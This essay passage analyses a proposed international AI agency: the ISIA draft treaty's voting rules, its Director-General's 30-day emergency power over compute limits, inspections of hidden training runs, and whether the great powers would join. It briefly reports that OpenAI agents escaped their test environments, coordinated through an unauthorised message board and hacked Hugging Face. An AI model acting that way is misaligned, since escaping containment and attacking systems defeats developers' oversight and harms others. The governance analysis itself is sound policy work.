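Governments have been just as brief. On 21 September, a group of 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the statement neither created an agency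 nor defined the thresholds.

Convening states depends on someone judging that a model has crossed a threshold, so it is less mild than it looks beside the other two tasks. If the director makes that judgment, he can put any country's laboratory on the agenda, much as the UN Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council under Article 99 of the Charter. If governments make it, they must first meet to decide whether to convene.

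Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who launched the statement with Norway's prime minister, personally prefers a body like the IAEA inside the UN. But he wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN's name, according to *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* on the Romanian site DCNews.

In Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not ask for an agency, although he had supported one modelled on the IAEA in 2023. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that when the summit closed, the request to member states was to begin discussions on such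 a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

Scholars too have written mostly about what an agency would do. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues sorted possible institutions into four kinds, ranging from a panel that builds scientific consensus to an organisation that sets standards and may monitor compliance. The same year Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. Whoever could withdraw a certificate could cut a country off from part of its trade, so how power is divided between the staff and the member states would matter at least as much as it does at the IAEA.

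### The draft for an International Superintelligence Agency

A detailed draft treaty accompanied a 2025 book arguing against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to verify limits on the computing power used to train AI, on large groups of AI chips and on certain research. Article III copies the three organs of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW): a Conference of all the parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General.

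The Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the Conference would elect the other ten by region for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | Council | A majority, or 8 if all 15 members vote |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Council | Two thirds, or 10 if all 15 members vote |
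| Change certain limits in an emergency | Director-General | None, for 30 days |
| Keep such a change after 30 days | Council | A majority of those present and voting |
| Create or disband a technical division | Director-General | None |
| Adopt the budget | Conference | One vote for each party |

Six Council members could therefore block an appointment or a recall. The five permanent members would need the support of one other member to do so.

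The quorum rule gives the same six members a wider power. A quorum is two thirds of the Council, or ten members. If six stay away, the remaining nine cannot lawfully decide anything, so a minority that would lose a vote on an inspection by nine to six could prevent the vote. The IAEA's Board has the same weakness in principle, but a boycott there would need twelve of its 35 members. The permanent seats also make a boycott easier to organise at the ISIA, because five of the six likeliest boycotters would already know one another well from the Security Council.

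The draft corrects some of the faults of the older agencies. A director-general would serve four years and could be renewed once, which rules out a third term. The draft also has a recall clause, which the IAEA Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention both lack. But the clause requires neither reasons nor a hearing, and the tribunal that ruled for José Bustani objected to the absence of both. Ten governments could dismiss a director-general over an inspection they disliked, and he would have a weaker case than Bustani had because he had accepted a post from which the Council could recall him.

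Funding would also work differently than at the IAEA. Parties would pay compulsory contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, and the voluntary contributions under Article III are meant for safety research and building members' expertise. It would therefore be harder for a government under inspection to ask who had paid for the visit.

Two omissions are more worrying. Article III calls the Director-General the "chief administrative officer", as the IAEA Statute does, but it omits the Statute's ban on instructions from outside. The Council's general power of oversight would place him under the governments collectively, but nothing in the article protects him from individual governments. He could also disband any of the agency's seven initial divisions, including the one for legal and compliance work. The Council could object only afterwards, when he would no longer have the lawyers most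 likely to tell him that he had exceeded his powers.

### Thirty days

Rules on AI training usually count the calculations a training run uses as a rough substitute for the finished model's abilities, which nobody can predict exactly. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a strict limit may become useless within months.

The draft therefore lets the Director-General, if he judges that "inaction poses a security risk", immediately change the limits on training calculations, the size at which a group of chips comes under the treaty, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council first seeks consensus, which he is supposed to help it reach, and votes if there is none after 24 hours.

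The director's power to lower the training limit under the draft goes well beyond the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency. Governments need not follow the WHO's recommendations, but a lower limit would bind the parties as soon as the director signed it. A company in the middle of a lawful training run could be in breach of the treaty that same day.

The best argument for letting the director lower a limit without a council vote is that waiting could do more harm than acting needlessly. An unnecessary reduction delays a company by up to a month, after which it can resume. If the danger is real, the model may already exist by the time the council votes, and somebody may have copied it.

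If the Council votes eight to seven against an emergency change, the change lapses after 30 days, but Article III has no rule against the Director-General issuing it again the next day. The eight members could use the Council's power of oversight to instruct him to stop. If he ignored them, they would need ten votes to recall him. A director-general with six loyal members could therefore lose every vote on his emergency measures and still keep them in force, 30 days at a time.

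A lawyer for the eight would answer that the approval requirement means nothing if reissuing the same text with a new date avoids it. I expect most courts would agree. But the Director-General would interpret the clause first, as the IAEA's Secretariat does with safeguards agreements, and a month is little time to bring a case.

A flat ban on reissuing would also apply to changes that nobody had voted down. If six members stayed away and the Council had no quorum, the change would lapse and the Director could not renew it, though the danger might be as great as before. The drafters could treat a rejection differently from a failure to vote. After a rejection, the Director could act again only on new evidence or with the Council's consent. After a failure to vote, he could renew the change once, and the absent members would have to attend if they wanted to end it.

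Article III covers "changes", so the director-general could presumably use this power to raise a limit as well as lower one. Looser limits could sometimes help with defence. Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's escaped agents because it faced fewer restrictions than American tools, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A director-general might want to relax a restriction on research for a similar reason, and a company might lobby him to do so.

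The other gap is that governments would have to turn the director's new limit into orders binding their own companies, and many could not do that within a month. The change might expire before half the parties had applied it. It would work mainly in the few countries with both large AI companies and quick regulators, where it would be needed most.

### A hidden training run

Many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on detecting cheating. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "Island", a single secure international laboratory for superintelligence research. Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that such a plan would need a way to find unauthorised projects everywhere else.

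In a hypothetical case, a government has satellite images and shipping records suggesting that a rival has put several thousand advanced chips in an undeclared warehouse. The government's intelligence service thinks the rival is training a model above the permitted limit and will finish in 60 days. Both countries belong to the agency.

Under rules like the IAEA's, the accusing government gives its material to the director-general. He has to satisfy himself that the material is genuine, which may take weeks if it is the only evidence. He then consults the accused state and asks for access. If it refuses, he reports to the Board, which can declare the visit essential and urgent by a simple majority, or 18 votes if all 35 governors vote.

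In North Korea, the IAEA Board made its demand 16 days after Hans Blix's formal request and found non-compliance after 51 days. On the same timetable, the finding would arrive nine days before the AI model was ready. This comparison makes the procedure look better than it was, because Blix had spent months collecting his own samples before he made the request, and his inspectors never got proper access to the buildings.

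Under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing government would start the inspection itself. Inspectors would go with as little as 12 hours' notice unless 31 of the Council's 41 members objected in time. They could stay for up to 84 hours, so they would probably leave within the first two weeks of the run.

To get this speed, the accuser would have to risk exposing its source and being inspected in return, which helps explain why no government has ever used the procedure for chemical weapons. AI companies would have even more to hide from foreign inspectors than chemical plants do. A state might let the warehouse keep running rather than open its own best laboratory to inspectors a week later.

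Under the ISIA draft, the inspection needs a majority of the Council, which is eight votes if all the members take part. The draft gives the Council 24 hours to reach consensus, but this rule appears among the provisions on technical changes. If it also covers inspections, the members could vote on the second day. That would be nearly as fast as the chemical weapons procedure, if the accuser can find eight governments willing to vote publicly for an inspection based on secret evidence.

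The accused state may be one of those voting, because Article III of the draft excludes neither the accuser nor the accused, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both. If the warehouse were in the United States or China, the accused state would also have a permanent seat and years of experience in finding allies among the other members.

| | IAEA-style rules | Chemical-weapons-style rules | ISIA draft |
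|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The director-general, then the Board if the state refuses | The accusing government | The Council |
| Votes | A simple majority to demand access, 18 if all 35 vote | None to proceed, 31 of 41 to stop | 8 if all 15 vote |
| Time to a decision | 16 days in the only contested case | 12 hours | About a day, if the consensus rule applies |
| Who gains from silence | The accused | The accuser | The accused |

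The Director-General's 30-day power would be of little use here. The run already breaks the limit, so lowering the limit changes nothing, and he has no computers to switch off. The power might help him if the warehouse held slightly too few chips to come under the treaty. He could lower the threshold, declare the site covered and ask for ordinary access, all before the Council voted. He would then be using a power over definitions as a power to inspect. I think he would be right to do this in a real emergency, but I also think the Council would never quite trust him again.

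Even if inspectors reached the site, they would be worse placed than Blix's team was at Yongbyon, because a computer leaves nothing like the microscopic particles that exposed North Korea. The operators could halt the training run and erase its records during the 12 hours' notice, but they could not easily remove thousands of chips and the cooling and power equipment around them. The inspectors might therefore prove that an undeclared data centre existed without proving what it had been used for. That should be enough for a finding, as it was in Syria, where the Board's grounds were the failure to declare a building. The Council would still not know whether a dangerous model was now on somebody's hard drive.

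### Whether boards are too slow

Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. If they are right, the techniques a treaty is meant to control could change several times between two ordinary board meetings. The IAEA's Board generally meets five times a year, and the agency takes about two years to develop a new safety requirement.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The Council of ICAO, the aviation agency, sits permanently, and an AI agency's Council could do the same. The 30-day power would cover the days before a vote. The draft also sensibly has the staff propose technical definitions for the Council to accept or reject, so its 15 diplomats do not have to write them.

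Meeting more often would not have prevented the worst delays at the IAEA, though. The governors met repeatedly during the 22 months they took to find Iran in non-compliance, and the 15 months they took to report it in 2026. They had the facts, but several of them wanted time for negotiation. An AI council would have the same reasons to wait, perhaps stronger ones, since the accused might be a large trading partner of most of its members. The useful remedy is a rule on what happens if the council does nothing. Under the 12-hour rule the inspection goes ahead, whereas the draft's default favours the suspect.

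The proposed agency could adopt the 12-hour rule for chemical weapons inspections, letting an inspection proceed unless three quarters of the Council (12 of 15 members) objected. Any four members could then allow an inspection to go ahead by not objecting. This would make the agency considerably more effective against hidden training runs. It would also make it harder to persuade the United States or China to join, although both accepted the rule for chemical weapons.

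### Whether software is too easy to hide

Afina and Lewis (2023) made the best-known version of this objection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the British think tank Chatham House. Nuclear weapons need special materials that few countries can make and that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can detect them and governments can stop others from getting them. AI is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses, and developers publish some models for anyone to download. They concluded that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. SiliconANGLE likewise contrasted enrichment plants, which inspectors can walk through, with models that companies train in data centres, where outsiders see little.

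Supporters of an agency reply that it should monitor hardware. Wasil describes some proposals that would have it monitor advanced chips and check their use, roughly as the IAEA tracks uranium. The ISIA draft has separate divisions for tracking chips and verifying how they are used. Afina and Lewis partly concede the point, writing that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers.

The reply works for training but fails for much of what comes after. A finished model is a file, and once its owner has published it or a thief has copied it, no inspector can count the copies. An agency that watches chips could therefore hope to know who is building the most powerful new models, but it could not control what people do with existing ones. The reply also gets weaker each time researchers learn to train a given model with fewer chips, which is another reason to let somebody adjust the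 limits quickly.

I suspect that uncertain evidence would change the director-general's job more than the objectors notice. With good physical evidence he can report a sample, but with poor evidence he has to report a judgment based on intelligence, electricity bills and engineers' explanations. Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, already does this on Iran, where he tells the agency's Board what he cannot verify and governments dispute his wording. Most of an AI agency's reports on suspected cheating might be like this, in which case the council would be voting largely on whether it believed one official.

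Afina and Lewis also objected in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that the fear of one distracted people from present harms. This objection has held up less well. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incident shows systems acting against their developers' intentions outside a laboratory, which in 2023 was mostly a prediction, though it does not show that AI could end civilisation.

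### Whether a strong director would abuse the post

Companies would have reason to influence a director-general who could make their work illegal for a month, and they have the money to try. Most of the people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for one of these companies or hope to, and his staff would come from that small group. He would also hold a list of the world's largest data centres and the details of their security, which intelligence services would want. Iran has already accused Grossi of passing on information of this kind.

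The director might also misuse the power in good faith. The draft lets him decide what counts as a "security risk", and someone who believes the next model could be catastrophic will see one in almost any delay.

Defenders of the draft can point to its limits on the director. The measures expire, he can serve at most eight years, and ten members can remove him. The draft lists only member states as voluntary contributors, so a company could not fund a programme as private donors may at the IAEA. I would add a duty to publish his reasons on the day he acts, with the evidence he can release, and a ban on working for an AI company for some years after he leaves office. These rules would be a small burden and would help prevent the cruder forms of capture.

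Taking power away from the director-general would not remove the danger of capture, because the council can be captured too. Governments with large AI companies would sit on it, some permanently, and would have strong reasons to protect those companies. Guterres warned in Barbados that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that two countries held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. A weak director-general under such a council could do little harm, but could also do little about a hidden training run in one of those two countries. OpenAI's suggestions deserve the same suspicion, because Altman wants a forum that could govern the laboratories, including his own.

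### Whether the great powers would accept one

The most obvious objection to a global AI agency is that the United States refuses to accept one. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and said that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. China's ambassador called for closer international cooperation at the same meeting, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing was not opposed to oversight within the UN. But being open to oversight does not mean China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

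Kratsios's sentence is a better argument for a secretariat than against one, because few governments can test a frontier model by themselves, and a competent international staff is one way for the rest to understand what they would be governing. His point about accountability is stronger, because people can vote out the legislators who regulate them but not a director-general in another country.

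Altman answers the refusal with the example of the IAEA, which governments founded in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. He takes this to show that rivals can cooperate over a dangerous technology. The example supports him less well than it seems to, because the comprehensive safeguards agreements bind states without nuclear weapons, and the two rivals were largely agreeing on how to inspect other countries. The most advanced AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect its most powerful members from the first day. The IAEA has never had to do that on comparable terms.

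Chemical weapons make a better precedent, since the United States, Russia and China all accepted inspections under the same rules as everyone else. But a great power can still abandon an agreement or protect an ally, as Wasil's cases show. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council after the OPCW had suspended Syria's privileges. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, two years after it took effect. Wasil also notes that Hiroshima gave the IAEA's founders a shared idea of the danger, while experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. He thinks inspectors can provide evidence that governments trust, but the major powers must still be willing to act on it.

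Enforcement might not have to go through the Security Council. At the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed limiting market access to those who agree to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. His proposal resembles Trager's certificates, and no permanent member could veto it. It would still need enough large markets to join, and an American government that regards the idea as a globalist scheme would probably respond with tariffs.

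Wasil thinks an agreement should last long enough to allow research on controlling advanced AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, but need not be permanent. Governments could more easily accept a strong director-general in such an agency, because they would know when his powers were due to end. They could set an expiry date for the whole treaty, as the draft does for the director-general's emergency measures.

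Meanwhile, governments are choosing weaker arrangements. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Afina and Lewis wanted a body modelled on the UN's climate panel, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its co-chair, the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September that the dangers were "real and imminent". He can publish the panel's assessment without a council's permission, but he has no inspectors if a government hides a data centre.
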